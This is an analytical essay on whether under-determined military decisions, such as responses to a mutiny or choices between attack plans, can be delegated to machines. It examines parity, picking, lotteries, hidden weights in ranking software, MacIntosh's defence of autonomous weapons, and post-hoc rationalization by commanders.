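# Delegating Under-determined Military Decisions to Machines, and the Role of Post-hoc Justification

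## What makes a military decision under-determined

A military decision is under-determined when the facts, the law and the orders in force leave two or more options acceptable and none of them best. Armies now use software that proposes targets and ranks plans, and some weapons select and strike targets with no further human involvement, so machines increasingly play a part in such decisions. One debate is about whether a commander or a government may hand such a decision to a machine. Another is about whether the reasons officials give for strikes, wars and weapons guided their decisions or came afterwards. The two debates are connected by the argument that if people often choose first and find their reasons later, less may be lost when a machine chooses.

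In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, the philosopher Kozlovski (2025) gives the example of a mutiny over unpaid wages, bad conditions or an overlong term of service. Commanders have responded to mutinies with negotiation, harsh punishment and, at the extreme, executions. The officer in charge has to consider what the soldiers did, the state of the unit and the timing, and has to weigh deterrence against reconciliation and justice against expedience. Several responses are valid, and more diligence, information or computing power would not reveal a best one. Kozlovski thinks it would be plainly absurd for a programmer to give every consideration a number and have a decision-support system (software that recommends or ranks options for a person who formally decides) find the best response by adding them up.

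The example is hypothetical and rather thin. The details of a real mutiny would narrow the choice, and a critic could argue that they would settle it. If the pay was months late and the soldiers hurt nobody, for instance, few people would defend executions. Reasons can rule out options in this way even when a decision is under-determined. Kozlovski needs only the claim that more than one option remains, perhaps paying the arrears and pardoning everyone, or paying the arrears and court-martialling the ringleaders. Philosophers have relied mostly on imagined cases to judge how often this happens in armies, and Kozlovski asks future researchers to establish it with real ones.

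### Missing facts, vague law and open reasons

An officer may hesitate over what to do with the mutineers only because he lacks information, such as whether the ringleaders threatened anyone or whether the back pay will arrive this week. Better intelligence would end that hesitation. Such a decision may well have a best answer that nobody has found yet, and a machine that searches records faster than a staff officer may help find it.

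Vague law leaves a decision open in another way. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, lists proportionality, necessity and distinction among the principles that the law of war imposes on weapons. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, but it sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". Two lawyers who agree on every fact of a planned strike may still disagree about whether it is lawful, as experts do in practice. An authority can draw the line, though, either through a court ruling or through a ceiling on civilian harm that a ministry writes into its rules of engagement.

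Neither remedy resolves the choice Kozlovski has in mind. Suppose the officer knows everything about the mutiny, and military law clearly permits both the pardon and the court martial. He still has good reasons for each option and nothing to rank them by. A superior can spare him the choice by ordering leniency, but the superior then has to make the same choice.

These situations are hard to tell apart in practice, since a commander is nearly always ignorant of something. In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang (2017) grants this but argues that ignorance need not be what makes the choice hard. On her account, a decision-maker does not need to know that neither option is better, only to be practically certain of it, which means confident enough given the stakes. Someone who is fairly sure of having turned off the kitchen lights can reasonably carry on to work, while someone who may have left an infant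 in a parked car needs to be much surer before doing the same. Chang concedes that practical certainty becomes harder to reach as the stakes rise. A choice between two strikes is closer to the car example than to the kitchen one, so an officer who declares that no best answer exists needs more evidence than someone choosing a meal. The officer can also use that declaration as an excuse for not looking any further.

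### Incommensurate options, parity and ties

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that people usually have several options, any of which they could take in accordance with reason or decline without going against it. He called this the "basic belief." Bridges (2023) explains in *Beyond Rationalism* that the basic belief is directed against a "rationalist" picture of agency, on which people typically do what they think the strongest reason supports. Software that ranks options by score follows the same picture. So does the theory of rational choice, according to Ullmann-Margalit (2007) in *Difficult Choices*. She argues that if the object is to maximize some value, a choice can be difficult only because the calculation is difficult, and on that view a sufficiently good computer removes the difficulty.

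Raz denied that options left open in this way must be equally good. He called two options incommensurate when neither is better and they are not equally good, as when a person chooses between a career in law and one as a clarinetist. This term is easily confused with "incommensurable", which other philosophers use for values that lack a common unit. The lack of a common unit does not make a choice open. As Kozlovski points out, there is no unit of justice for measuring two immigration policies, yet a policy that rejects applicants because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair quotas. Kozlovski's own term, "reasons underdetermination", covers cases in which the reasons establish neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. It is narrower than under-determined decision as defined above because it excludes exact ties.

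Chang uses what she calls the Small Improvement Argument to show that the lawyer and the clarinetist are not simply tied. Her example is about desserts because a diner has authority over what tastes good to her. The diner tries a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier. The cook then adds whipped cream to the pie, and the diner finds it tastier than the plain pie. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been equally tasty, the improved pie would have to be tastier than the sorbet too, but she may reasonably find that it isn't. If so, the two were never equal, and since she knows her own taste, missing information can't explain why she found neither tastier. Chang cites some empirical work suggesting that people do make such judgments.

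From this Chang concludes that options can compare in a fourth way, parity, besides being better, worse or equally good. *The Possibility of Parity* illustrates it with the question of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Philosophers still discuss this example, including Padoan (2026) in *On the Possibility of Parity*. *Hard Choices* defines two options as on a par when the difference in value between them is greater than zero but favours neither. Each of the four relations has a fitting response.

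| How A compares with B | Does the difference favour one option? | Is the difference greater than zero? | Fitting response, according to Chang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes, A | Yes | Choose A |
| Worse | Yes, B | Yes | Choose B |
| Equally good | No | No | Pick either |
| On a par | No | Yes | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | There is no difference in value to describe | – | Plump for one, outside the reach of reason |

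In this vocabulary, a person commits when she puts her will behind some feature of an option and so gives herself a reason that did not exist before. If she commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, she may make it true that she has most reason to become a philosopher. She drifts when she takes an option because it is easiest or pleases her parents, without putting her will behind any feature of it.

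Other philosophers accept the phenomenon but reject the explanation. *Imperfect Reasons and Rational Options* (2012) endorses the basic belief but traces it to "imperfect" reasons, which support achieving an end without favoring any particular way of achieving it. An order to cut a supply line, for example, might give a commander reason to destroy one of four bridges but no reason to choose any particular one. *How It All Relates*, a thesis from Lund University, denies that any hard comparison involves parity or incomparability. On its account, one of the three ordinary relations always holds, but in some hard comparisons vagueness leaves it indeterminate which one.

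The dispute has consequences for delegation. If one option in a hard case is better, a machine could in principle identify it when an officer does not. If the case is vague or the options are tied, settling it arbitrarily seems harmless, and a machine can do that as well as anyone. Chang objects that the vagueness account would make any arbitrary way of resolving a hard choice rational, and so would fail to capture what is hard about it. She thinks it is irrational to flip a coin between careers that are on a par. But she also counts drifting as a rational response, which makes her position less strict, since someone who drifts into law because it is the easiest option exercises little more judgment than someone who flips a coin.

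### Picking

Picking means selecting among acceptable options without a reason to prefer the one selected. The term comes from *Picking and Choosing*, a 1977 paper by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. By the paper's definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences over the alternatives determine what they take. When they are indifferent, they pick. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a guest who may take only one candy from a bowl of identical ones. She contrasted it with Leibniz's remark that there can be no choice among absolutely indifferent things, since choice must have some reason. The guest still takes a candy, and nobody thinks she is irrational for doing so.

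Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, sets out three situations in which the 1977 paper defends picking as rational. In the first, a supermarket's cans of pickles are so alike that it doesn't matter which one the shopper takes. In the second, a contestant must open one of two identical doors, one of which hides a treasure. The choice matters a great deal, but nothing visible distinguishes the doors. In the third, a traveller who could compare hotels in detail may reasonably book any decent one to save time. The military counterparts are identical shells in a rack, two unscouted routes of which one may be mined, and a supply stop that a hurried quartermaster picks from a map. Of these, only the shells are a true tie. The two routes are a case of ignorance, and the quartermaster could have found reasons to prefer one stop but judged that they were not worth the effort of finding.

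None of these resembles the mutiny, where the options are very different and the officer has reasons for each. But Ben-Menahem stresses that the paper ends by suggesting that even our most significant decisions may be cases of picking rather than choosing. She finds this convincing as a description of how people behave. She rejects Ullmann-Margalit's later, stronger claim that people cannot have reasons for their most fundamental commitments. People do revise such commitments, she argues, when they see where these have led.

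Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, says that when reasons do not settle a decision, the agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. He calls this picking, and distinguishes it from acting on a hunch, following brute desire, and using a formal lottery such as a coin toss. He holds that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. An officer who chose a court martial over a pardon has to show why it was better, while one who picked it has to show that both were acceptable and that nothing ranked one above the other, and has no further reason to offer for selecting it.

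### Two plans and a weight

A small calculation shows how reasons can leave a choice open even after someone has put numbers on everything. A staff compares two plans for taking a town and scores each out of ten on speed and on the safety of civilians. Plan A scores 8 on speed and 4 on safety. Plan B scores 5 and 8. Let *w* be the weight that speed deserves, between 0 and 1, so that safety receives 1 − *w*. The totals are then

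A = 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*

B = 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 3*w*

and they are equal when 7*w* = 4, that is, at *w* = 4/7 or about 0.57. Above that weight A wins, and below it B wins.

Suppose a commander could reasonably choose any weight from 0.4 to 0.7. Plan B leads by 6.8 to 5.6 at a weight of 0.4, and plan A leads by 6.8 to 5.9 at 0.7. Neither plan is best across the whole range, and learning more about the town will not change that, because the scores already take the facts into account.

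The calculation also shows that the plans are not tied. Raising both of A's scores by 0.2 gives a plan A+ with a total of 4.2 + 4*w*. This is higher than A's total at every weight, but the crossing point with B moves only from 0.57 to about 0.54, still well inside the range. A+ therefore beats A but not B, just as the pie with cream failed to beat the sorbet. *The Hardness of the Practical Might* (Tenenbaum 2024) defines options as incommensurable when neither is better and some improvement to one beats the original without beating the rival. If 4/7 were the only reasonable weight, the plans would be tied, and any improvement to A, however small, would make it the winner. Over the wider range, A needs more than 1.2 extra points on each score to lead at every weight.

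A staff that compares plans two at a time can end up with a worse plan than it started with. It exchanges A+ for B because B is not worse, then exchanges B for A because A is not worse than B, but A is worse than A+ on both counts. Chang notes that, in general, once options can be on a par, "not worse than" no longer carries over from one pair to the next.

The arithmetic is consistent with both Chang's view and that of her critics. A philosopher who explains such cases by vagueness will say that "better plan" has as many precise meanings as there are reasonable weights. Anyone who acts has to adopt one of these meanings arbitrarily, which the literature calls precisification. Chang will say that the plans are on a par and that the weights represent this only crudely, because speed and civilian lives have no common unit.

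On either account, a machine that ranks the two plans uses a weight that came from someone. A weight of 0.6 puts A first, by 6.4 to 6.2, while 0.55, the midpoint of the range, puts B first, by 6.35 to 6.2. Using the midpoint is also somebody's decision, though it may look neutral. In older systems, a programmer typed the weight in. A system that learns from data instead picks up a trade-off from examples that people selected, perhaps past commanders' choices or reviewers' ratings. A program that kept the whole range from 0.4 to 0.7 would return both plans without ranking them.

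### Weapons, planning software and advice on war

Delegation means letting a person or system make a choice that one had the authority to make oneself. Militaries can delegate to machines in several ways, and arguments about one do not automatically apply to another. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that, throughout the debate on "military AI", critics often attack one type of system and draw conclusions about all of them.

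Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Warfare* calls such weapons "out of the loop", as distinct from weapons that do nothing without a human action and weapons that a person supervises and can override, though it notes that supervised and fully autonomous weapons differ in degree. Its examples are a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area, the United States Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. These machines make few open choices in the moment. Iron Dome, for example, checks the direction and speed of an incoming object. The under-determined decisions are mostly made earlier, when a commander decides where and for how long to switch the weapon on, or when an engineer decides how much doubt about a target to tolerate.

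With a decision-support system, a person still decides, at least formally. Wood and colleagues describe what such systems do using the "OODA loop", a model in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. The software gathers intelligence into one picture for the first two steps, and it can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action for the third. Kozlovski names Lavender and Maven as military systems that recommend targets. The characteristic worries about decision-support systems are that their framing of the options will displace the user's judgment, and that the user will show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Neither worry applies in the same form to a sentry gun, which presents no list of options to anyone. Meaningful human control, which is human control effective enough to ground responsibility, also requires different things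 in the two cases.

Tolk and Kunde (2010), in *Decision Support Systems*, describe a 1999 NATO code that sorted military decisions into simple, automatable and complex. A decision was simple when "to know is to decide", and automatable when knowing would settle it but was not yet possible. Computers could take over simple decisions and help with automatable ones. Complex decisions were "the domain of the decision maker", and machines could support them but not make them. By definition, knowledge settles both simple and automatable decisions, so the mutiny and the two plans would have to count as complex. The scheme has no category for a trivial tie, which knowledge does not settle but a machine could settle without loss.

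Advice on whether to go to war is also formally decision support, but it goes to a president or cabinet making an executive decision, one that the office-holder has the authority to make at their discretion. The options may be an invasion, sanctions or further talks, which differ far more than two plans for taking one town. Tolk and Kunde observed that commanders most need help with unique decisions, while the mathematical methods of their day helped mainly with routine ones such as finding a route or storing ammunition. The methods have changed greatly since then, but advice on war is still hard to check because an adviser has no record comparable to a route planner's thousands of journeys.

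### Justification after the fact

A post-hoc justification is a reason first put forward after the decision. It may be a good reason, and it may even be the one on which the decision-maker acted. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which the agent acted. Parfit (2001) gives the case of a hotel guest who jumps into a canal, falsely believing that the building is on fire. The guest had a motivating reason but no normative one. Kozlovski mentions the reverse case in a footnote, where a hiring system recommends rejecting a candidate because of her skin colour, and it later emerges that she had forged her diploma. The forgery was a normative reason to reject her, but nobody acted on it.

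The operative reason is the consideration that led the decision-maker to choose. Rationalization is post-hoc justification that presents a different reason as the operative one. If the employer in Kozlovski's footnote said the company rejected the candidate because of the diploma, that would be rationalization, even though the diploma was forged and the rejection was defensible.

Three tests help to detect it. Suppose a colonel orders the fast plan, A, civilians die, and the colonel then explains that an enemy reserve was only hours away.

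The date when the reason first appears is the easiest thing to check. If the orders or the radio log from before the attack mention the reserve, the justification is not post-hoc. If the reserve is first mentioned at the inquiry, the justification is post-hoc but may still be honest, since officers in a hurry leave much unwritten and governments keep some of their reasons secret. An early date does not prove that the reason is honest, because a staff can prepare a cover story in advance.

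A harder test is whether the decision would have changed without the reason. If the reserve had been a week away, speed would have mattered less, and the staff might have scored plan A at 6 for speed instead of 8. Its total would then be 4 + 2*w*, which exceeds B's only when *w* is above 0.8, so B would have been the better plan across the whole reasonable range. If the colonel would have ordered A even then, the reserve did not cause the order. An investigator can't rerun the battle, and so has to look at what the same colonel did in similar situations. The test can also mislead when two reasons were each sufficient, because removing either one would not change the decision even though both influenced it.

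The last test is how the colonel responds when the reason fails. Suppose the inquiry finds that there was no reserve. That alone proves nothing against the colonel, who may have sincerely believed there was one, as Parfit's guest believed there was a fire. But if the colonel then says that plan A was meant to protect the brigade's own soldiers, and offers a third reason when that one fails too, it begins to look as if the colonel is finding reasons to fit the decision. The colonel might still have held all three reasons from the start, so the date of each matters again.

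Under-determined decisions make post-hoc justification harder to detect, because a respectable justification is available whichever way the decision goes. Whoever ordered plan A can say that speed deserved a weight of 0.65, and whoever ordered plan B can say that it deserved 0.45. Both figures are reasonable, so an inquiry cannot tell from the quality of the argument whether the weight was chosen before the order or after it. An officer who merely picked would have to say that both plans were acceptable and that nothing favoured the one chosen. That answer may be accurate, but an inquiry that wants to know why A was better than B will not readily accept it, which gives the officer a motive to supply a weight.

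## The case for delegating open choices to machines

In *Fire and Forget*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2021) defends weapons that complete an attack without further human decisions once activated. His opponents want a person to decide at the last moment whether a weapon kills. Mary Ellen O'Connell regards that moment as the last chance to reconsider, and MacIntosh likens it to the final call to a governor who may stay an execution. Peter Asaro argues that public morality expects meaningful human control over weapons and that the law should codify this expectation.

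MacIntosh asks readers to choose between a bad person who would kill someone who doesn't deserve to die and a good robot that would kill only someone who does. He thinks we would pick the robot, and concludes that human control cannot be what matters. He proposes instead "meaningful moral control", which means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about.

The robot in this example has a right answer to find, whereas an under-determined decision has several acceptable answers, so the principle has to be adapted. The obvious way is to count a machine as under moral control as long as it chooses only acceptable options. In the mutiny, it could pardon the ringleaders or court-martial them, but not have everyone shot. Nobody can then complain that the machine might choose wrongly among the acceptable options, because none of them is wrong. However, an officer who chooses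 only acceptable options meets the same standard, so the principle gives no reason to prefer the machine. Any such reason has to come from the particular cases MacIntosh goes on to describe.

### Plans, threats and consciences

MacIntosh assumes a decision-maker who wants to maximize moral expected utility and who respects the laws of war as far as her information allows. For each action *a*, she multiplies the moral value *V* of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds the results:

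EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

He argues that such a person will sometimes do best to activate a weapon and leave it alone. A commander may judge, for example, that she sees the facts and moral issues most clearly at launch, and that the fighting will confuse her or tempt her to give up a sound plan.

When a choice is open, a staff that keeps exchanging one plan for another can end up with a worse plan than it started with. A machine that keeps to the first acceptable plan avoids this, but so does a commander who refuses to reopen the question. This risk is therefore a reason to delegate only when people can't trust themselves to keep to a plan.

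The formula requires a single value for each outcome, but in an open choice several values are reasonable, as with the weight given to speed. Somebody must therefore settle the values before MacIntosh's decision-maker can calculate, and settling them is the open part of the decision.

MacIntosh thinks a commander should reconsider if she learns new facts, such as that many more people will die than she expected, but not merely because she feels the compassion she foresaw, since she has already allowed for it. He considers an objection drawn from Martha Nussbaum that someone who plans a killing that justice seems to require, and then cannot face doing it, may have learned that justice requires mercy. He accepts that some actions teach in this way, and for those he would keep the weapon recallable or build a machine that also learns. In other cases, he thinks, the commander already knows how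 horrible killing is, and she can still study the film and interview witnesses afterwards. Doing so may improve her next decision, but it cannot help the people already killed.

Threats give another reason for not reconsidering. A threat to attack unless the enemy meets a demand works only if the enemy expects the side making it not to change its mind. Following David Gauthier, MacIntosh argues that if it was rational to adopt the strategy, it is rational to carry it out, even after the threat has failed. He admits that many philosophers contest this, asking why anyone should fulfil a nuclear threat that deterred no one when credibility can no longer matter. He answers that people who adopt a strategy come to care about implementing it. For those who still doubt that a person could rightly carry out the threat, he suggests automating it, since it may be moral to arrange for something that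 it would be immoral to do oneself.

This last suggestion goes beyond under-determined decisions, because if carrying out the threat would be wrong, it is not one of the acceptable options. The argument works better when a government could acceptably answer an attack with either a limited strike or sanctions, and commits in advance to the strike by assigning it to a machine, so that the enemy will expect it.

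MacIntosh's argument about conscience fits open choices more closely. Suppose nobody doubts that some people must die so that many can live. A person who did the killing might suffer crippling trauma, or might become callous and more likely to do evil later. She could avoid this by deciding that someone has to die and leaving a machine to carry out the decision. A sophisticated enough machine could also decide whether anyone has to die at all. MacIntosh compares this with the chain of command, where commanders are protected from moral fatigue because they let subordinates decide exactly whom to kill and when. A machine, moreover, has no conscience that the decision could injure. He also imagines a firing squad of drone operators who can each track and recall their own drone. Each might recall his drone if he found it was likely to be the fatal one, until nobody had carried out the killing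 or one operator bore the guilt alone.

Open choices may burden the conscience in a distinctive way, because someone who picked one of two permissible targets cannot say why these people died and not the others. MacIntosh gives no figures on how often soldiers suffer from this or whether delegation would help, and a commander might instead feel guilty about switching the machine on. He also grants that a commander is arguably still to blame if she deliberately hands authority to someone she knows is likely to abuse it, or to a highly unpredictable machine.

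### The grenade and the shrapnel

In MacIntosh's best-known comparison, an attacker must stop a few people in a room to save many others. The attacker can throw a grenade, or move around the room at super speed with a sack of shrapnel, pushing the pieces into people's bodies. Some pieces are large enough to kill, some will maim and others will injure only temporarily. Stopping everyone takes all the pieces, so an attacker who uses the sack has to decide which piece goes into which person. MacIntosh stipulates that both methods have the same effect, but he judges placing the shrapnel by hand morally worse.

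Since the effect is the same, the difference must lie in how each victim came to be killed, maimed or spared. The attacker with the sack makes a separate decision about every person, without a good reason for any of them, while the attacker with the grenade makes one decision and the outcome for each person is effectively random. MacIntosh concludes that some killings are less bad for being random and less deliberate, and that robots can "randomize and so democratize violence." A grenade is enough in a closed room, but over a large open area, with little information and little time, he would use an autonomous weapon that attacks targets of opportunity with grenade-like munitions.

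Suppose five people are in the room, and the attack will kill one, maim two and lightly injure two. If the grenade works as a fair lottery, each person has a 20 per cent chance of death, a 40 per cent chance of maiming and a 40 per cent chance of light injury. With the sack, the attacker's decision makes one person certain to die and the other four certain to survive. The casualties are the same, but under the lottery everyone faces the same risks beforehand.

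This reasoning assumes, as MacIntosh himself states, that everyone in the room is morally equal as a target. In his reverse case, the attacker knows that one man is a father, another a psychopath, and a third unlikely to harm anyone in the future. MacIntosh then wants the attacker to decide carefully about each person, killing the psychopath and doing only enough to the others to get them out of the war. MacIntosh's *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law* (2014), an earlier conference draft that uses the same comparison, adds that the attacker might not harm the others at all. With five people in the room, a fair lottery would leave the psychopath alive four times out of five and kill the father just as often as the psychopath.

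The comparison also changes several things at once. MacIntosh credits the grenade's moral advantage jointly to its randomness, the delegation and the attacker's making only one questionable decision. But the attacker with the sack also touches every victim. Even if this attacker drew lots to decide who received which piece, many people would probably still find the scene much worse than a grenade. If so, some of the horror comes from pushing metal into bodies by hand rather than from deliberate selection.

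MacIntosh also cites the impersonality of machines in response to the objection that people killed by robots die without dignity. He argues that someone killed by a human may suffer more from knowing that the killer could show mercy but won't, whereas being killed by a machine is more like dying in a natural disaster. He concedes that death at human hands is sometimes preferable, since someone might choose a gentle death from a loving spouse over a euthanasia machine.

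If the potential victims are all equally liable, nobody has a reason to prefer one to another, so choosing among them is a tie, like choosing a shell from a rack. Choosing between a pardon and a court martial is not a tie, because the options are very different and there are good reasons for each. The grenade example therefore supports delegating the mutiny decision only if chance is also an acceptable way to settle choices of that kind.

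### Lotteries where reasons run out

The social theorist Jon Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, argues that when we have no reason to choose one alternative, candidate or victim over another, we might as well select one at random. He applies this to exact ties, to options whose differences are not worth the effort of discovering, and to incommensurable claims, as when a hospital has to compare a teenager's need for treatment with a middle-aged man's. According to Guénard and Landemore's interview *When the lottery is fairer than rational choice*, by 2008 he had gradually moved away from theories of rational choice and towards chance in cases where deliberation is plainly impossible.

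Using lotteries to choose between incommensurable options is controversial. Icard explains in *Why Be Random?* that, on the standard picture in Bayesian decision theory, randomizing is rational only when the options look equally attractive, which incommensurable options do not. Chang's objection to coin flips also weighs against using lotteries here. Elster, however, makes only the modest claim that when a person decides alone against a passive environment, reason sometimes permits a lottery but rarely if ever requires one.

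In war, an opponent is often trying to predict what a commander will do, and reason may then require the commander to randomize. Elster notes that commanders deploy troops at random to keep the enemy guessing. They do not do so because the options are open, so the practice does not support lotteries in cases like the mutiny.

Even if any arbitrary method is permissible, Elster gives several reasons for preferring a lottery to a rule such as choosing the tallest candidate. A lottery is simple and applies everywhere. People can't injure themselves to escape it, as men have done to escape military service. It gives no hidden advantage, whereas height may correlate with things nobody wants to reward, such as income. It also takes away officials' power to favour friends and punish enemies. If a colonel has to send one of two equally suitable companies down a dangerous road, drawing lots prevents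 the colonel from sparing the company with a friend in it. This last reason is a strong one because it applies even when the options are open and nobody could prove favouritism from the decision itself.

Lotteries are nevertheless rare. Elster thinks this is because people dislike admitting that reason has limits and prefer "the rituals of reason". He quotes the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who imagined Congress investigating a commander who had chosen a ruinous strategy by throwing dice. Elster thinks people would judge the commander by the result, however sound the decision to randomize had been beforehand. A self-interested commander would do better to adopt a fixed strategy, even knowing that it might not be the best one against that opponent. The officer at the inquiry described earlier, who picked a plan and then needed a reason for it, faces the same pressure.

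A lottery still requires people to make decisions. They must choose to hold it, decide which options to include, and match those options to the possible results. Elster points out that another lottery cannot settle the matching every time, so at some stage a person must simply pick. Peter Stone's condition for justifying a pick also applies to lotteries, so using one does not justify ignoring a ranking that exists. In Elster's example, a teacher randomly downgrades one A paper in ten to a B so that the other B students feel better. The downgraded students could rightly insist on their proper grades.

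### How a lottery differs from a hidden weight

Most software that ranks targets or plans applies weights to the options rather than choosing at random. An observer who cannot see the weights may find the result as arbitrary as a coin toss, but the difference becomes clear when the software makes the same kind of decision many times. Suppose an army faces the earlier choice between plans A and B at a long series of similar towns.

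| How the army decides | Plan used | Average speed score | Average civilian safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | A about half the time | 6.5 | 6 |
| Software with speed weighted at 0.60 | Always A | 8 | 4 |
| Software with speed weighted at 0.55 | Always B | 5 | 8 |

Both weights are reasonable, and any of the three methods produces an acceptable plan for a single town. Over the whole campaign, however, the weight of 0.60 consistently favours speed over civilians, and a change of 0.05 reverses the pattern at every town, while the coin favours neither. Whoever set the weight therefore made, perhaps without knowing it, a policy for the campaign.

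*Social Randomization*, an article on lotteries for public decisions, describes them as relying on external processes with presumably equal probabilities instead of on individual arbitrariness. A hidden weight does not fit this description, because it is somebody's individual choice built into a machine. Software can run a lottery, but only if someone designs it to. A language model that samples its answers at random fits the description only in part, because its odds come from its training and few users know them.

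MacIntosh's weapon for open ground is not clearly a lottery either. A machine that attacks targets of opportunity will hit the people its sensors detect most easily, perhaps the slow or those without cover, so Elster's warning about hidden correlations applies. The selection might still be random in what he calls the epistemic sense, which requires only that all outcomes be equally likely as far as anyone knows. His example, from a seventeenth-century treatise, is two travellers who let the flight of the next bird decide their road. But engineers who test the sensors will soon learn which people they detect most easily, and the selection will then no longer be random even in this sense.

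Unequal odds need not be unfair if people know about them and can defend them. In its 1832 land lottery, Georgia gave orphans, veterans and heads of families two chances and other citizens one. Public weights can also work without a lottery. In 1945 the United States Army used a point system to decide which soldiers would go home first, and it chose the factors and their weights after surveying soldiers and civilians. Elster thinks the system succeeded because most people agreed that contribution to the war effort mattered most, and because contribution was easy to measure. He doubts that anyone could repeat that success in more complex settings, such as a draft for a war in progress. Proportionality looks more like these harder cases, since people disagree about how to measure military advantage and how to weigh it against civilian lives.

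A lottery meant to be fair can still be biased. In the American draft lottery of 1940, officials drew from serial numbers 1 to 9,000, and no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. The probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 15 × 10^40. Poor mixing also biased the 1970 draft, and officials fixed the problem only in 1971. People also tend to see bias in lotteries that are fair. The mathematician William Feller, writing about German bombing of Britain, observed that random events look clustered to an untrained eye. A machine that chose fairly among permissible targets would sometimes strike the same district several times in a row, and the residents would have reason to suspect bias unless they could check how the machine worked.

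### Law as rules and law as argument

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that the rule of law requires people to automate the law as far as possible, including by implication the law of war. The rule of law is meant to have people live by principles applied impartially for everyone's benefit, but human judges and officials are biased, weak-willed and easily tired. Engineers could take their time building robots without these failings, and colleagues and interest groups could check the programs for bias. MacIntosh concludes that anyone who values the rule of law should want such robots to administer it.

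He adds that a robot would need to master only one part of the law's work, since nobody expects a police officer, judge or legislator to master all of it. He also argues that people tolerate some error from human officials and should tolerate as much from machines. His military example is a government that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use the weapons for revenge. Autonomous weapons that the government programmed itself might bring a more lasting peace.

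MacIntosh acknowledges that his argument may rest on a mistaken picture of law. In his "rote" conception, law consists of unambiguous rules that officials apply literally and without exceptions. In the "deliberation" conception, law is a continuing argument in which people propose ambiguous rules, interpret them and dispute whether they apply. Proportionality fits the deliberation conception much better because it leaves "excessive" undefined.

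He defends automation on the deliberation conception too. Parking enforcement and tax collection would still be close to rote. For harder cases he describes how he thinks judges work. One reading of a case strikes a judge as right, and she then justifies it from statutes and earlier decisions. Those materials could usually have supported other readings as well. A machine could do something similar in these steps:

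1. The parties each present an interpretation.
2. The machine picks one at random.
3. It searches past cases for statements that would entail the corresponding verdict.
4. If it finds them, it presents them as premises and the verdict as the conclusion. If not, it tries another interpretation.

MacIntosh thinks people who did not know about the coin toss might find the result perfectly plausible as law. If the legal materials leave a case open, he would first let the machine consider which judgment has the best social consequences, and randomize only if that does not settle it. He concludes that machines can produce good enough law, partly because all law is only ever good enough.

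This conclusion preserves only part of the original argument. On the rote conception, automation would perfect the rule of law, because a tireless and unbiased machine would reach the right verdict more often than a person. On the deliberation conception, however, open cases have no uniquely right verdict. MacIntosh has shown at most that the machine's verdicts in these cases would be acceptable, which makes automation permissible but not required. The machine would still have the advantage of being free of fatigue and favouritism.

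Random choice would also treat like cases differently. Two commanders who planned identical strikes could receive opposite verdicts because the coin fell differently, which impartial administration is supposed to prevent. The designers could have the machine follow its own precedents, but then one coin toss would decide every similar case afterwards, acting as a hidden weight.

The condition that people do not know about the coin toss is also troubling. Elster's lotteries are fair partly because everyone can see that the outcome was random. MacIntosh's machine chooses at random and then produces a legal argument for the verdict. If readers mistook that argument for the actual reason, they would be accepting a rationalization.

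MacIntosh says that knowing the law includes knowing when to break it, so a blindly obedient machine would not fully understand what law is. A full moral agent would have to choose the right actions for the right reasons, justify its choices, learn from mistakes and have goals it cares about. He would hold a machine accountable instead of its makers or users only if it could genuinely choose its own goals.

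### The argument from post-hoc justification

The judge MacIntosh describes settles on a reading first and justifies it afterwards, and so does his machine. This is close to the argument that people lose little by delegating open choices, because they often find their own reasons for these choices afterwards. But MacIntosh does not argue that judges or commanders misreport their reasons. He bases his conclusion on how acceptable the machine's verdicts would be.

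Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, report that several prominent cognitive psychologists think people "fabricate reasons for their actions after committing them", and they count this among the human failings that robots would not share. Drawing on a paper by Joseph Nadeau, they argue that responsibility requires free will, and that an action is free only if there were reasons for it beforehand. They claim that humans rarely act on such reasons, while a machine built on a theorem prover or a neural network always does, and conclude that only androids can act ethically.

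Umbrello and colleagues' argument is about human action in general, and it is weak when applied to open choices. They use "ethical" to mean complying with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and every option left in an under-determined decision complies. Acting on prior reasons gives a machine no advantage there either, because those reasons do not rank the options. A weight in its code could rank them, but people would have to supply that weight. Umbrello and colleagues also offer no evidence that commanders in particular invent their reasons, and their recommendation applies only if machines can tell combatants from civilians at least as well as people can.

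The argument about open choices is therefore best treated as a reconstruction from these materials:

1. In an under-determined decision, the facts, the law and the orders leave several acceptable options and none best.
2. When people settle such decisions, the reasons they give for preferring one option are often not the reasons that led them to it.
3. A machine can stay among the acceptable options at least as reliably as the person it replaces.
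4. In such decisions, a human choice is worth preserving mainly because reasons guide it.
5. So replacing the person with a machine often loses little.

The first premise is a definition, while the second is an empirical claim that depends on officers rationalizing their choices, not just explaining them late but honestly. Experiments on how people explain their choices are relevant to how common such rationalization is.

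Even if people often rationalize their choices afterward, that would not show that they choose at random. A colonel who invents a reason at the inquiry may have acted on a different one, such as a wish for promotion or a sense of the ground that he could not put into words. Ambition would strengthen the case for replacing him with a machine, but if he had a good sense of the ground, replacing him would lose valuable judgment, even though he explained his choice badly.

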